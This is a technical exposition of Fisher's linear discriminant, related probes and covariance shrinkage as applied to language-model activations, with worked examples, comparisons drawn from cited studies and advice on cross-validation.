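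Σ_W⁻¹δ ∝ δ − [v/(v + σ²)] (fᵀδ) f.

If v is much larger than σ², the reading direction is almost perpendicular to f, so the unrelated feature barely affects the score. If f and δ are 60 degrees apart, the reading direction is then about 30 degrees from δ.

Braun notes that Fisher's direction aligns with the mean difference when the classes have equal, spherical covariances. More generally, they align whenever δ is an eigenvector of Σ_W. The angle between them also depends on the coordinates. Changing coordinates from x to Bx, for any invertible matrix B, turns δ into Bδ and w into (Bᵀ)⁻¹w. The score wᵀx and the separation stay the same, but the angle generally changes, and whitening reduces it to zero. Because training only partly determines the coordinates, we could infer little about how a network works from the 62-degree angle in the example alone.

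With K > 2 classes, the vectors μ_k − μ span the mean-shift subspace, and the vectors Σ_W⁻¹(μ_k − μ) span the reading subspace. The two subspaces have the same dimension, at most K − 1, but they coincide only if Σ_W maps the mean-shift subspace to itself. Naowarat and colleagues compare estimators of both subspaces. Fisher's method and the weights of a logistic regression estimate the reading subspace, while the covariance between activations and one-hot labels estimates the mean-shift subspace.

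The subspace to use depends on the purpose. For recognising the concept, projecting onto the reading subspace preserves every Fisher ratio. Projecting onto the mean-shift subspace can discard coordinates that would have cancelled noise, which in the worked example reduces the separation from 2 to 1.12. For removing the concept, the mean-shift subspace is the safer choice, since projecting it out makes the class means equal. Projecting out w instead leaves a mean difference of (1.76, −0.44), with 78% of the original squared length, so another probe could still find the concept.

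Neither subspace separates the concept from a nuisance variable that correlates with the labels. In Marks and Tegmark's statements about cities, such as "The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine", truth has a correlation of 0.85 with the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigns to the text, so both δ and Σ_W⁻¹δ can partly reflect how probable the text is. The correlation is −0.63 for the negated versions, so pooling the two kinds of statement cancels part of this effect in the mean difference.

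### Logistic regression and the mass-mean probe

A logistic regression models the log odds of a class as wᵀx + b and chooses the weights that make the observed labels most probable. If the two classes are normally distributed with means μ₁ and μ₂ and the same covariance Σ_W, the difference between their log densities is

(μ₁ − μ₂)ᵀΣ_W⁻¹x + constant.

The quadratic terms xᵀΣ_W⁻¹x cancel because the covariances are equal. The best weights are therefore Σ_W⁻¹δ, and with unlimited data, logistic regression finds Fisher's direction. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) is the classifier that assumes normal classes with a shared covariance, though people often use the name for Fisher's method too.

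LDA and logistic regression can differ on finite samples. LDA estimates means and a covariance, which uses the data well if its assumptions roughly hold. Logistic regression fits the boundary directly and does not assume a distribution for x. If a hyperplane separates the fitted examples perfectly, as it usually can when d exceeds n, the unregularised weights grow without limit. Marks and Tegmark point out that their direction then converges to the one with the widest margin between the classes, which depends only on the examples nearest the boundary.

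Marks and Tegmark wanted a probe that would keep track of both directions. Their mass-mean probe takes the mean difference, θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻, as its candidate for the truth direction and has two versions, where σ(·) is the logistic function:

p(x) = σ(θᵀx) and p_iid(x) = σ(θᵀΣ⁻¹x).

Here Σ is Σ_W, the covariance of the activations after subtracting each class's mean, so the corrected version is the same as LDA. It also gives the correct probability if the classes are equally common and normally distributed with a shared covariance, and the data are centred.

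They used the corrected version only when testing a probe on held-out examples from the dataset it was trained on, and used the uncorrected version for other datasets. The correction is specific to one Σ_W, and the features that interfere with truth in statements about cities may not vary in the same way in statements about numbers.

They compared the mass-mean probe with logistic regression and with contrast-consistent search, a method that uses pairs of opposite statements without truth labels. The mass-mean probe generalised less well than the other two in LLaMA-2-7B, but about equally well in the 13B and 70B models. In these larger models, all three kinds of probe classified more than 95% of statements about Spanish vocabulary correctly after being trained on statements of the form "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y". Adding the mean difference to activations also usually had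 a larger effect on the models' answers than adding the other probes' directions, which accuracy alone would not have shown.

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) uses the mass-mean probe alongside a linear support vector machine, logistic regression and a small neural network. It describes the mass-mean probe and the support vector machine as based on geometry, and the other two as based on statistics. This distinction concerns how one estimates a direction, since the corrected mass-mean probe and logistic regression estimate the same direction when the classes are normal with equal covariances.

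### Canonical correlation with one-hot labels

Canonical correlation analysis takes two sets of variables and looks for a weighted sum of each such that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible. Suppose one set is the activation x and the other is the one-hot label. A weighted sum of one-hot labels simply assigns a number to each class. For a given w, the numbers that correlate best with wᵀx are the class means of wᵀx, and the squared correlation is the share of the variance of wᵀx that lies between classes:

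ρ² = wᵀΣ_B w / wᵀ(Σ_B + Σ_W)w = J(w)/(1 + J(w)).

This increases with J, so canonical correlation analysis and Fisher's method find the same directions, with

ρ² = λ/(1 + λ).

In the worked example, λ = 0.5 and ρ² = 1/3. For the six points, λ = 2.5 and ρ² = 0.71. ρ² is easier to report than the Fisher ratio because it lies between 0 and 1, while the Fisher ratio has no upper limit.

Whitening with the total covariance Σ = Σ_B + Σ_W therefore gives the same subspace, and the eigenproblem becomes Σ_B w = ρ²Σw. So for two classes, ordinary linear regression of a 0/1 label on the activation also gives Fisher's direction, and the regression's R² is ρ². This equivalence holds exactly in a sample too, as long as S_W is invertible and the class weights are the same throughout.

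### Equal Fourier power, different separability

The separation depends on the direction of δ relative to the scatter, as well as on the sizes of the two. If we swap the variances in the worked example, so that Σ_W = diag(0.25, 4), Δ² rises from 2 to 16.06, even though the mean difference and the total within-class variance stay the same.

*Convergent Evolution* shows that this matters for a common way of studying how language models represent numbers. Researchers take the vectors a model stores for the numbers 0 to 999 and compute their Fourier transform, which measures how strongly the vectors vary with each period along the number line. Spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 have led them to conclude that a model represents remainders, such as whether a number is even or what its last digit is.

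To relate the spikes to Fisher's method, divide N numbers into T classes by their remainder after division by T, where T divides N. A wave that repeats every T numbers has the same value at all members of a class, so its Fourier coefficient depends only on the class means. If Φ_T is the total power at period T and its harmonics, then

tr(S_B) = Φ_T/N.

The spikes therefore measure how far apart the class means are. The remaining power, apart from the constant term, gives tr(S_W), the total scatter within classes. Neither says which directions the scatter occupies. The largest Fisher ratio satisfies

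Φ_T / [N(T − 1) λ_max(S_W)] ≤ λ_max(S_W⁻¹S_B) ≤ Φ_T / [N λ_min(S_W)].

The upper limit holds because the between-class variance along a unit vector is at most tr(S_B), and the within-class variance is at least λ_min(S_W), the smallest eigenvalue of S_W. For the lower limit, S_B has at most T − 1 nonzero eigenvalues, and they sum to tr(S_B), so the largest is at least tr(S_B)/(T − 1). Along its eigenvector, the between-class variance equals that eigenvalue and the within-class variance is at most λ_max(S_W). The upper limit is (T − 1) λ_max(S_W)/λ_min(S_W) times the lower one.

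A one-dimensional example in the paper illustrates this. It represents each number n as A times the remainder when n is divided by T, plus B times the number of complete blocks of T below n. With N = 1,000, T = 10 and A = 5, the between-class variance is 206 for any value of B. If B = 0.03, the ten classes form separate groups and the Fisher ratio is about 275. If B = 31, the classes alternate along the line, the ratio falls to about 0.0003, and no linear classifier can exceed 10.9% accuracy. The power at period 10 is the same in both cases.

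The researchers found the same pattern in trained networks. They trained a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, and an LSTM, an older recurrent architecture, on the same 10 billion tokens of text. The LSTM had more Fourier power at period 10, but its largest Fisher ratio was about 100 times smaller than the transformer's. A linear probe identified the last digit from the transformer's vectors with 86.5% accuracy, or a κ of 85 on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. On the LSTM's vectors, the probe did no better than chance.

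The ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of S_W was 8,569 in the LSTM. With T = 10, the upper limit on the Fisher ratio is then about 77,000 times the lower limit, so the Fourier power hardly constrains separability. Adding residual connections, which carry each layer's input forward alongside its output, reduced the eigenvalue ratio to 1,048 and raised κ to 39. This fits the explanation, although residual connections also change other things about a network.

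The probe results are stronger evidence than the Fisher ratios because the probe accuracies come from ten-fold cross-validation, which tests each probe on vectors it was not trained on. The vectors have 1,024 dimensions, but S_W has rank at most 990 because it is computed from 1,000 numbers in ten classes, so the bound applies only after a projection to fewer dimensions. Even after the projection, a Fisher ratio computed from the same vectors that determined the direction will be too high.

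### Comparing a target with a background

The same eigenproblem works for other pairs of covariances. If C_T is the covariance of a target set, which contains the variation of interest, and C_N that of a background set, which contains only nuisance variation, we can maximise vᵀC_T v / vᵀC_N v by solving

C_T v = λ C_N v.

*Efficient Image Splicing Localization via Contrastive Feature Extraction* (2019) uses this method under the name cPCA++. In its setting, the target and background sets contain the same strong noise, and only the target also contains a weaker signal. If the signal adds ccᵀ to the background covariance C_N, the target covariance is C_T = C_N + ccᵀ. The direction with the highest ratio of target to background variance is C_N⁻¹c, and that ratio is 1 + cᵀC_N⁻¹c. This direction has the same form as the two-class solution, with c in place of δ. Ordinary principal components of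 the target could instead follow the noise. Fisher's method is the special case with target covariance Σ_B + Σ_W and background covariance Σ_W. Using Σ_B + Σ_W instead of Σ_B as the target gives the same directions and adds 1 to each eigenvalue.

*Contrastive Principal Component Analysis* (2017) introduced an earlier method, which subtracts the background covariance instead of dividing by it. It takes the leading eigenvectors of C_T − αC_N, where the analyst chooses α. With α = 0 this is ordinary principal component analysis of the target, and as α grows, the directions move towards those in which the background does not vary. If α equals the largest generalised eigenvalue, the leading direction maximises the ratio. Dividing removes the need to choose α, but *Capturing patterns of variation unique to a specific dataset* (2021) notes that it requires inverting the background covariance, which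 may be impossible in high dimensions. The paper also finds no clear way to extend the ratio to several backgrounds.

Dasgupta, Tanvir and Zhong (2026), in *Invariant Features in Language Models*, apply the ratio to activations. For each prompt, they collect paraphrases and versions with a different meaning, and subtract the prompt's final-token activation from that of each variant. The differences due to changed meaning form the target matrix, and those due to paraphrasing form the background matrix. They do not centre the differences, so a consistent shift in one direction counts towards the variance, whereas centring each set separately would remove it. They add a small multiple of the identity to the background matrix to make it invertible, then make the resulting directions perpendicular before projecting.

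Tanvir and Zhong (2026), in *Fisher-IRG*, later tested this method as a baseline for a new one. They projected activations from seven language models onto 16 dimensions and checked whether a held-out paraphrase was closer to the original prompt than a sentence with a different meaning was. The covariance method ranked the pair correctly 91.4% of the time, compared with 91.6% for a random subspace of the same size, 94.5% for contrastive principal component analysis, and 94.9% for the full activation. The poor result may be due to the small number of paraphrases. Each prompt had only ten, some of them held out for testing, so the background matrix covered fewer than ten of several thousand directions. In every other direction, the denominator was only the small constant they had added.

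The Fisher information matrix measures how strongly a model's output probabilities respond to small changes in an activation, so it is distinct from the covariances in Fisher's discriminant despite the shared name. Tanvir and Zhong found that using it in place of the covariances produces subspaces almost perpendicular to the ones the covariances give.

### Equal means and curved boundaries

Concentric rings are one case in which the class means coincide and Fisher's method finds nothing. Another is when the classes differ only in spread. Suppose the activations of both classes are normally distributed around zero along some direction, with standard deviations of 1 and 3. Assigning examples more than 1.57 units from zero to the wider class and the rest to the narrower class would be correct 74% of the time, but Fisher's method would not find this direction.

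Even a one-sided threshold would be correct 62% of the time in this example. *Convergent Evolution* claims that no linear probe can classify remainders above chance when Φ_T is zero and the class means are therefore equal. Taken as a claim about accuracy, this is too strong, because the theorem in *LEACE* rules out only an improvement in expected loss.

Quadratic discriminant analysis, which *Subspace Ordering for Maximum Response Preservation in Sufficient Dimension Reduction* (2025) reviews, allows each class to have its own covariance Σ_k. The log odds between classes j and k then include the term −½xᵀ(Σ_j⁻¹ − Σ_k⁻¹)x, so the boundary can be curved. The subspace must include the directions in which the inverse covariances differ, so it can have more than K − 1 dimensions. The method is much harder to use with activations because it requires estimating a separate d × d matrix for each class.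 The target–background ratio can also detect differences in spread, but a high ratio does not guarantee good classification. In the example above, the variance ratio is 9 and the best accuracy is 74%.

Marks and Tegmark observed a problem similar to that of equal means in LLaMA-2-13B. In its early layers, true and false statements about cities separate in one direction, and their negated versions separate in the opposite direction. One explanation they suggest is that these layers represent whether the city and country are closely associated, which makes a statement true without "not" and false with it. If we pooled equal numbers of both kinds of statement and the two separations were equally large, the differences would cancel and Fisher's method would find no direction for truth. A classifier could still use the combination of association and negation to identify true statements, but it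 would need a curved boundary. In later layers, the two separations align, so Fisher's method can find a direction that works for both kinds.

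## Estimating within-class covariance from too few examples

Fisher's method gives the most weight to directions in which activations vary little within classes. This is right when we know the population covariance Σ_W, but in practice we have only an estimate, S_W. In a small sample, the estimated variance in some directions is far too small, or even zero. Σ_W has d(d + 1)/2 distinct entries, about 8.4 million when d = 4,096, while a study may have only a few hundred examples.

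### Directions with no variance in the sample

The deviations of n_k examples from their own class mean sum to zero, so at most n_k − 1 of them are linearly independent. With K classes and n examples in total, the rank of S_W is therefore at most n − K. With 30 examples of each of ten digits, the rank is at most 290, so the estimated within-class variance is zero in at least 3,806 of the 4,096 dimensions.

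If the sample means differ along one of these directions, the Fisher ratio has a positive numerator and a denominator of zero. All the examples of a class then have exactly the same score, which statisticians call data piling. *Geometric Insights into Support Vector Machine Behavior using the KKT Conditions* (2017) notes that such directions exist for two classes whenever d ≥ n − 1.

Three points in a plane show why. Let class A contain (0, 0) and (2, 1), and let class B contain (1, 3). Projecting onto (−1, 2) gives scores of 0 and 0 for class A and 5 for class B. If we relabel the points so that (0, 0) and (1, 3) form one class, projecting onto (−3, 1) gives 0 and 0 for that class and −5 for the other point. In general, when d ≥ n − 1 and the points are not degenerate (as three points on a line would be), we can choose any n values and find a weighted sum of the coordinates, plus a constant,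 that gives those values at the n points. We can therefore reproduce even labels assigned by coin toss, with an infinite Fisher ratio.

Software often handles a singular matrix with the Moore–Penrose pseudo-inverse, which inverts the nonzero eigenvalues and leaves the others at zero. Multiplying the pseudo-inverse of the total covariance by the difference between the sample means gives the piling direction with the widest gap between the two piles. Using the pseudo-inverse of S_W instead removes every piling direction and keeps only the part of the mean difference that lies in the n − 2 dimensions where the sample shows within-class scatter. Both calculations give Fisher's direction when there are plenty of examples, but they give perpendicular directions when d ≥ n − 1.

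In the earlier example of two normal classes with means 5 units apart in 4,096 dimensions and 20 examples per class, the best direction would classify 99.4% of examples correctly. By a large-sample approximation, the estimated mean difference and the piling direction would each classify about 73% of new examples correctly, and the direction from the pseudo-inverse of S_W about 52%. The pseudo-inverse does worse because it uses only the 38 dimensions in which S_W is nonzero, and these contain only about 1% of the squared length of the mean difference.

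This matches a general result. According to *Sequential Linear Discriminant Analysis in High Dimensions Using Individual Discriminant Functions* (2022), Bickel and Levina proved in 2004 that for two normal classes with a shared covariance, the error rate of Fisher's rule tends to 1/2 as d/n grows without limit.

### Inflation when the inverse exists

With slightly more examples than dimensions, S_W has an inverse and the software reports no error, but the results can still be badly wrong. Let ν = n₁ + n₂ − 2, and divide by ν instead of n when computing S_W, which makes it unbiased. For normal data, the estimate of the squared Mahalanobis distance then has the expected value

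E[Δ̂²] = ν/(ν − d − 1) × [Δ² + d(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)].

The term d(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) is the squared distance that sampling noise adds, on average, between the whitened sample means. The factor in front comes from inverting S_W, since E[S_W⁻¹] = ν/(ν − d − 1) × Σ_W⁻¹. For normal data, the sample means are independent of S_W, so we can multiply the two expectations.

With d = 100, 100 examples per class and no true difference, the formula gives Δ² = 198/97 × 2 = 4.08. The best threshold for two equally common normal classes has accuracy Φ(Δ/2), which would be about 84% here, even though the labels are meaningless. The factor of 198/97 comes from the spread in the eigenvalues of S_W. If the true variance is 1 in every direction, they range from about 0.08 to 2.9, so the inverse gives some directions about 12 times the weight they should have.

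When the classes do differ, the estimated accuracy rises with d while the real accuracy falls. For large d and n with equal classes, the accuracy of the fitted direction on new examples is approximately

Φ( Δ²√(1 − d/ν) / (2√(Δ² + d(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))) ).

The table uses 100 examples per class. In the last two columns Δ = 2, so the best possible accuracy is 84%.

| d | Estimated accuracy, no true difference | Estimated accuracy, Δ = 2 | Accuracy on new examples, Δ = 2 |
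|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 59% | 85% | 83% |
| 50 | 72% | 90% | 78% |
| 100 | 84% | 96% | 72% |
| 150 | 96% | over 99% | 65% |
| 190 | over 99% | over 99% | 56% |

If d < ν − 1, we can solve the first formula for Δ² to get an unbiased estimate, (ν − d − 1)/ν × Δ̂² − d(1/n₁ + 1/n₂). This estimate can be negative. It corrects the size of the separation on average but leaves the direction as noisy as before.

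For K classes, ν becomes n − K, and the Fisher ratios have the expected sum

ν/(ν − d − 1) × [tr(Σ_W⁻¹Σ_B) + d(K − 1)/n].

With ten classes of 1,000 examples each and d = 4,096, the expected sum would be 6.2 even if there were no true differences between the classes, or about 0.7 for each of the nine directions. Kumar and colleagues had between 0.7 and 2.4 problems per dimension. At 2.4, the factor ν/(ν − d − 1) is still about 1.7, and at 0.7, S_W has no inverse.

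A related result for two classes holds even if the data are not normal. If we shuffle the labels and regress them on the activations, the average R² (which equals ρ²) over all shuffles is exactly d/(n − 1), as long as the activations span d dimensions. With 200 examples and d = 100, the average is 0.50. When d = n − 1, it reaches 1 and data piling occurs.

### Reducing the dimensions first

One remedy is to project the activations onto their leading r principal components and run Fisher's method there. If the components form the columns of V, the direction is

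w = V(VᵀS_W V)⁻¹Vᵀ(m₁ − m₂).

The analyst only has to invert an r × r matrix, but must choose r, which can be at most n − K and should be much smaller. With 200 examples and r = 20, the average R² for shuffled labels is 20/199, or about 0.10.

But PCA can discard the concept, because it ranks directions by total variance without using the labels. Suppose the within-class variances of two coordinates are 100 and 1, and the class means differ by 3 along the second coordinate only. If the classes are the same size, the total variances are 100 and 3.25. Keeping one component leaves only the first coordinate, and accuracy falls from 93% to 50%. PCA could likewise discard the low-variance sycophancy direction described earlier.

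In other data, the leading components carry much of the useful information. Ressel and Gardi (2025), in *Linear Dimensionality Reduction for Word Embeddings in Tabular Data Classification*, predicted three salary categories from 300-dimensional vectors representing job descriptions. Accuracy rose steeply over the first ten components, then slowly, and never exceeded the 59.16% that logistic regression reached with all 300 dimensions. Removing the leading components lowered accuracy considerably.

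Estimating the principal components also takes enough examples. *Bayesian Fisher's Discriminant for Functional Data* (2014) cites a result that PCA can amount to a random projection when d is much larger than n. But PCA doesn't use labels, so one can estimate the components from activations on a large amount of unlabelled text and keep the labelled examples for estimating S_W.

### Adding a ridge or shrinking the covariance

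A ridge term adds the same amount μ to the variance in every direction:

w = (S_W + μI)⁻¹(m₁ − m₂).

If q is an eigenvector of S_W with eigenvalue s, the ridge changes the weight on q from qᵀ(m₁ − m₂)/s to qᵀ(m₁ − m₂)/(s + μ). The weight barely changes when s is much larger than μ. When s is much smaller, the weight is about qᵀ(m₁ − m₂)/μ, which is the component of the mean difference along q times a factor shared by all such directions, so a spuriously small variance can no longer make q dominate the discriminant.

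Linear shrinkage, which *Sequential Inverse Approximation of a Regularized Sample Covariance Matrix* (2017) reviews, instead averages the estimate with a multiple of the identity:

Ŝ = (1 − λ)S_W + λτI, with τ = tr(S_W)/d.

The constant τ is the average variance per coordinate, so shrinkage preserves the total variance. Dividing Ŝ by 1 − λ gives S_W + μI, with μ = λτ/(1 − λ). The two methods therefore produce the same set of directions, which runs from the piling direction (or Fisher's direction, if S_W has an inverse) to the mean difference. They differ only in how the analyst picks a direction from that set.

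Shrinkage reduces class separation even when Σ_W and δ are known exactly. In the earlier example with Σ_W = diag(4, 0.25) and δ = (2, 0.5), the separation is 2 with no ridge, 1.47 with μ = 1 (equivalent to λ = 0.32), and 1.12 in the limit of large μ, where the direction becomes the mean difference. With few examples, the reduction in noise can far outweigh this loss.

The calculation is cheap when n is small. If R is the n × d matrix of deviations from the class means, so that S_W = RᵀR/n, then

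(S_W + μI)⁻¹ = (1/μ)[I − Rᵀ(nμI + RRᵀ)⁻¹R].

The right-hand side requires inverting only an n × n matrix. As μ approaches zero, the matrix in square brackets becomes the projection onto directions with no sampled within-class variance. The direction of the ridge solution therefore approaches the piling direction, whereas the pseudo-inverse of S_W maps the piling direction to zero.

Papers on language models use different shrinkage targets and notation. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses τI with λ fixed at 0.1. In *Search for Truth from Reasoning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) note that S_W can be close to singular even when n exceeds d. They write the target as I, without τ, so the effect of a given λ depends on the units. It would be slight if the average variance were 100 and drastic if it were 0.01. In *Probe-Free Low-Rank Activation Intervention*, Jiang,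 So and colleagues (2025) had fewer than ten examples per question with d = 4,096, so they assumed one covariance for all questions and shrank it towards its own diagonal. Their β is the weight on the sample covariance, so a larger β means less shrinkage.

The best ridge can be negative. *Optimal Test-Data Piling in HDLSS Classification with Covariance Heterogeneity* (2022) describes work on the limit in which d grows while n stays fixed. Under certain conditions in that limit, new examples also pile up along some directions, and a negative ridge within a low-dimensional subspace can give the direction that separates them best. This result is about a limit, so it is a poor reason to try negative values on a typical set of activations.

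### Choosing the amount of shrinkage

The analyst can choose μ or λ by cross-validation nested inside the fitting examples, or calculate λ from a formula. The formulas minimise the expected sum of squared errors in the entries of the covariance matrix. For n independent normal vectors, *Shrinkage Algorithms for MMSE Covariance Estimation* (2009) gives the optimum as

λ = [(1 − 2/d) tr(Σ²) + tr(Σ)²] / [(n + 1 − 2/d) tr(Σ²) + (1 − n/d) tr(Σ)²].

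When deviations are taken from K class means, n − K replaces n. λ depends mainly on D, the effective number of dimensions. When D is small compared with d, λ is approximately (D + 1)/(n + D + 1). With d = 4,096 and n = 200, the full formula gives λ = 0.10 for D = 20, 0.34 for D = 100 and 0.87 for D = 1,000. If all the variances are equal, D = d and λ = 1.

This is called the oracle value because it depends on the unknown Σ. Ledoit and Wolf's 2004 method estimates it without assuming a normal distribution:

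λ = Σᵢ‖rᵢrᵢᵀ − S_W‖² / (n²‖S_W − τI‖²), or 1 if this is larger than 1,

where rᵢ is the deviation of example i from its class mean and ‖·‖² is the sum of squared entries. The numerator, divided by n², estimates the sampling error of S_W, and the rest of the denominator measures how far S_W is from the target. Oracle Approximating Shrinkage assumes normal data and repeatedly puts its latest estimate of the covariance into the oracle formula, which leads to

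λ = [(1 − 2/d) tr(S_W²) + tr(S_W)²] / {(n + 1 − 2/d)[tr(S_W²) − tr(S_W)²/d]},

again with a maximum of 1. *Extending the Oracle Approximating Shrinkage to General Distributions* (2026) drops the assumption of normality.

Both methods need only the activations and their class means, and neither requires a search, but they assume the examples are independent. Copying every example ten times leaves S_W unchanged and divides the Ledoit–Wolf λ by ten, so ten near-identical paraphrases of each question would lead to far too little shrinkage. Both methods also choose λ to minimize the sum of squared errors in the covariance estimate, which depends mostly on errors in the largest variances. Fisher's direction is most sensitive to errors in the smallest variances, so the λ that gives the best covariance estimate may not give the best classifier.

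Ressel and Gardi found that replacing the 300 dimensions with two unregularised Fisher directions reduced cross-validated accuracy from 59.16% to 55.92%. They tried a range of shrinkage values, and shrinkage of about 0.7 recovered about two percentage points. They also split the 300 coordinates into equal blocks and ran Fisher's method on each block, which is a compromise between a full covariance and a diagonal one. Blocks of 25 worked best in cross-validation, but the best score on the competition's public leaderboard came from blocks of 10 with shrinkage. That score may be optimistic if they used it to choose the block size.

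### Diagonal covariances and the plain mean difference

A diagonal covariance keeps the variance of each coordinate and sets the covariances to zero, which gives wⱼ = (m₁ⱼ − m₂ⱼ)/sⱼ², where sⱼ² is the within-class variance of coordinate j. It has nothing to tune, and it replaces 8.4 million estimates with 4,096. Bickel and Levina argued for this independence rule in high dimensions because ignoring correlations can cause less error than estimating them, as Fisher's discriminant does.

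How much separation the independence rule can lose depends on the correlations. Suppose we scale each coordinate to have variance 1 within classes, and let κ be the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of their correlation matrix. If we know the variances exactly, Kantorovich's inequality implies that the rule keeps at least 4κ/(1 + κ)² of the full separation Δ². This is 64% for κ = 4 and 33% for κ = 10. *A ROAD to Classification in High Dimensional Space* (2010) gives an example with known covariances in which the independence rule misclassifies 30.9% of examples and Fisher's rule 6.7%. It also shows that the two rules are equally good only when the scaled mean difference is an eigenvector of the correlation matrix.

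The diagonal rule also depends on the coordinate axes. Rotating the activations changes the variances on the diagonal, and so changes the classifier. A ridge doesn't have this problem, since μI is the same after any rotation.

Full shrinkage (λ = 1) leaves only τI in the shrinkage formula, so w is proportional to the plain mean difference, m₁ − m₂. This is the best direction for classification when the true within-class variance is equal in all directions. In that case, with d = 100, 100 examples per class and Δ = 2, it would classify about 79% of new examples correctly, compared with 72% for the unregularised Fisher direction. However, the mean difference does not reduce the weight on noisy directions, no matter how many examples are available. The best amount of shrinkage for steering may also differ from the best amount for classification.

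### Balanced samples with k examples per class

Few-shot studies usually draw exactly k examples from each class. *Exact Degeneracy Under Balanced k-Shot Sampling* (Qu, 2026) shows how this can make one family of discriminant methods fail completely. These methods write each direction as a weighted sum of the n training examples, so an n × n matrix replaces S_W. With K balanced classes, this matrix subtracts the class average from each example's weight and divides by K. Its eigenvalues are 1/K, repeated n − K times, and 0, repeated K times, whatever the activations are. For 77 classes with five examples each, Qu found 308 eigenvalues of 1/77 and 77 zeros.

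A comparison between classes gives every member of a class the same weight, so this matrix maps it to zero. Qu's original software used a pseudo-inverse that discarded whatever the matrix maps to zero, including all the information about differences between classes. Only rounding errors remained for the variant that divides between-class by within-class variance. Its accuracy shifted by up to 57 percentage points when the number of processor threads changed, since that number affects the order in which a computer adds numbers. The accuracy of other affected variants shifted by up to 12 points. Qu confirmed the same eigenvalue pattern in residual-stream activations from a generative language model.

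An early version used a small ridge, and three variants gave identical accuracies. Qu mistook this for an error and replaced the ridge with the pseudo-inverse, but the accuracies were correct, because the variants converge on the same directions as the ridge approaches zero. Restoring a ridge, chosen by cross-validation within the training examples, beat the best original variant in 45 of 48 combinations of dataset, embedding model and k. With k = 2, though, each cross-validation fold trained on one example per class and had no within-class variance, so every ridge gave the same score.

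Qu then tested ordinary linear discriminant analysis with Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage on four text datasets: banking requests (Banking77), general requests to an assistant (CLINC150), question types (TREC) and news topics (AG News). Qu estimated the covariance from the deviations of all classes together, rather than shrinking each class's covariance separately as some software does, because separate shrinkage fails with two examples per class. The table shows accuracy on Banking77 with five examples per class. Nearest centroid assigns each example to the class with the closest mean, so it corresponds to complete shrinkage.

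| Method | MiniLM (d = 384) | BGE-large (d = 1,024) | E5-Mistral (d = 4,096) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned logistic regression | 79.7% | 85.4% | 72.0% |
| Nearest centroid | 76.8% | 84.6% | 60.2% |
| Ridge, with cross-validation | 76.3% | 82.6% | 74.3% |
| Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage | 77.1% | 82.1% | 76.0% |

On E5-Mistral, shrinkage beat both logistic regression and nearest centroid in all 16 combinations of dataset and k, by averages of 3.1 and 7.1 points. On BGE-large, it did worse than nearest centroid in all 16. Dimension alone doesn't explain the difference, because the advantage remained after Qu used PCA to reduce E5-Mistral's vectors to 1,024 dimensions. A plausible explanation is that E5-Mistral's vectors vary much more in some directions than in others, so distances between them predict class poorly until one corrects for that variation. Qu did not measure this directly, and E5-Mistral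 was the only model of its type in the study.

Regularisation adds almost nothing to the running time. On TREC with five examples per class, fitting and testing took 0.01 seconds with Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage and 0.06 seconds with the cross-validated ridge, while fine-tuning a model took several seconds.

### Four ways to invert the covariance in HERALD

In *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026) compared ways of inverting S_W in HERALD, a detector of harmful prompts. HERALD finds a Fisher direction at every layer from the last-token activations of harmful and safe prompts. It projects each new prompt's activations onto these directions and passes seven features of the resulting sequence, such as its final value, to a small neural network. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and have a maximum of 100. The last two rows come from a separate comparison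 of directions.

| Direction | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | OLMo2 7B | 100 training examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher, raw inverse | 61.3 | 59.8 | 63.7 | 52.1 |
| Fisher, diagonal covariance | 85.2 | 84.9 | 88.2 | 78.3 |
| Fisher, fixed ridge of 0.01 | 86.0 | 85.9 | 89.0 | 81.7 |
| Fisher, Ledoit–Wolf | 86.3 | 86.3 | 89.3 | 79.6 |
| Mean difference | 85.8 | 85.5 | 88.5 | not reported |
| Random direction | 77.2 | 76.9 | 79.9 | not reported |

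In Mohammad and Bayazıt's results with 100 examples, Ledoit–Wolf beats the diagonal covariance but scores lower than the fixed ridge (79.6 against 81.7), although they write that it has a particular advantage over both. With the full training set, Ledoit–Wolf leads the ridge by only 0.3 or 0.4 points, less than the 0.5 they treat as statistically significant. The comparison at 100 examples appears to cover only Llama on one benchmark, so it doesn't show that a fixed ridge is better in general.

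The direction computed with the raw inverse of S_W scores far below even a random direction. Mohammad and Bayazıt attribute this to having far fewer training examples than dimensions. That explanation fits the score with 100 examples but not the scores with the full training set, which must contain more than 10,000 examples because they report results for a subset of that size. With 10,000 examples and d = 4,096, sampling error in S_W would reduce d′ by only about a quarter. Rounding error is a more likely cause. If some coordinates are almost exact linear combinations of others, S_W has eigenvalues so close to zero that rounding errors dominate its inverse. A ridge would fix this too.

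On all three models, the mean difference scores within 0.8 points of Ledoit–Wolf and higher than the diagonal covariance. The directions may differ more than these small gaps suggest, because HERALD combines projections from every layer and its neural network can partly compensate for a poor direction; even random directions score 77 to 80.

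## Scoring a subspace on examples it was not fitted to

When the dimensions outnumber the examples, Fisher's method can separate the fitted examples under almost any labelling, so a high score on them means little. Cross-validation provides unseen examples from a limited dataset by splitting it into parts and scoring each part on a subspace fitted to the others. The result is trustworthy only if the held-out part does not influence the fit.

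### Splitting by question and fitting on the training folds

With five parts, or folds, the procedure is as follows.

1. Divide the sampling units, such as questions, among the folds. Put every activation from the same unit in the same fold, and keep the class proportions similar across folds (stratification).
2. Set one fold aside. Use only the other four to compute the mean for centring, the principal components, S_W, the amount of shrinkage and the directions, and to choose the layer and the number of dimensions.
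3. Apply all of these unchanged to the held-out fold and compute its score.
4. Repeat for the other four folds and average the five scores.

Each fold produces a slightly different subspace, so the average score describes the fitting procedure rather than any one subspace. Analysts usually fit the final subspace to all the examples, and because it uses more data, it tends to score slightly higher on new examples than the cross-validated average. Principal components computed beforehand from separate, unlabelled text can stay the same in every fold because they don't depend on the test examples.

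The unit to hold out depends on the claim. Holding out individual questions tests whether a truth direction works for new questions on the same topics, but a claim about new topics requires holding out whole topics. Varoquaux (2017), in *Cross-validation failure*, similarly advises keeping all of a person's brain scan sessions in the same part of the split, since otherwise a classifier can succeed by recognising the person.

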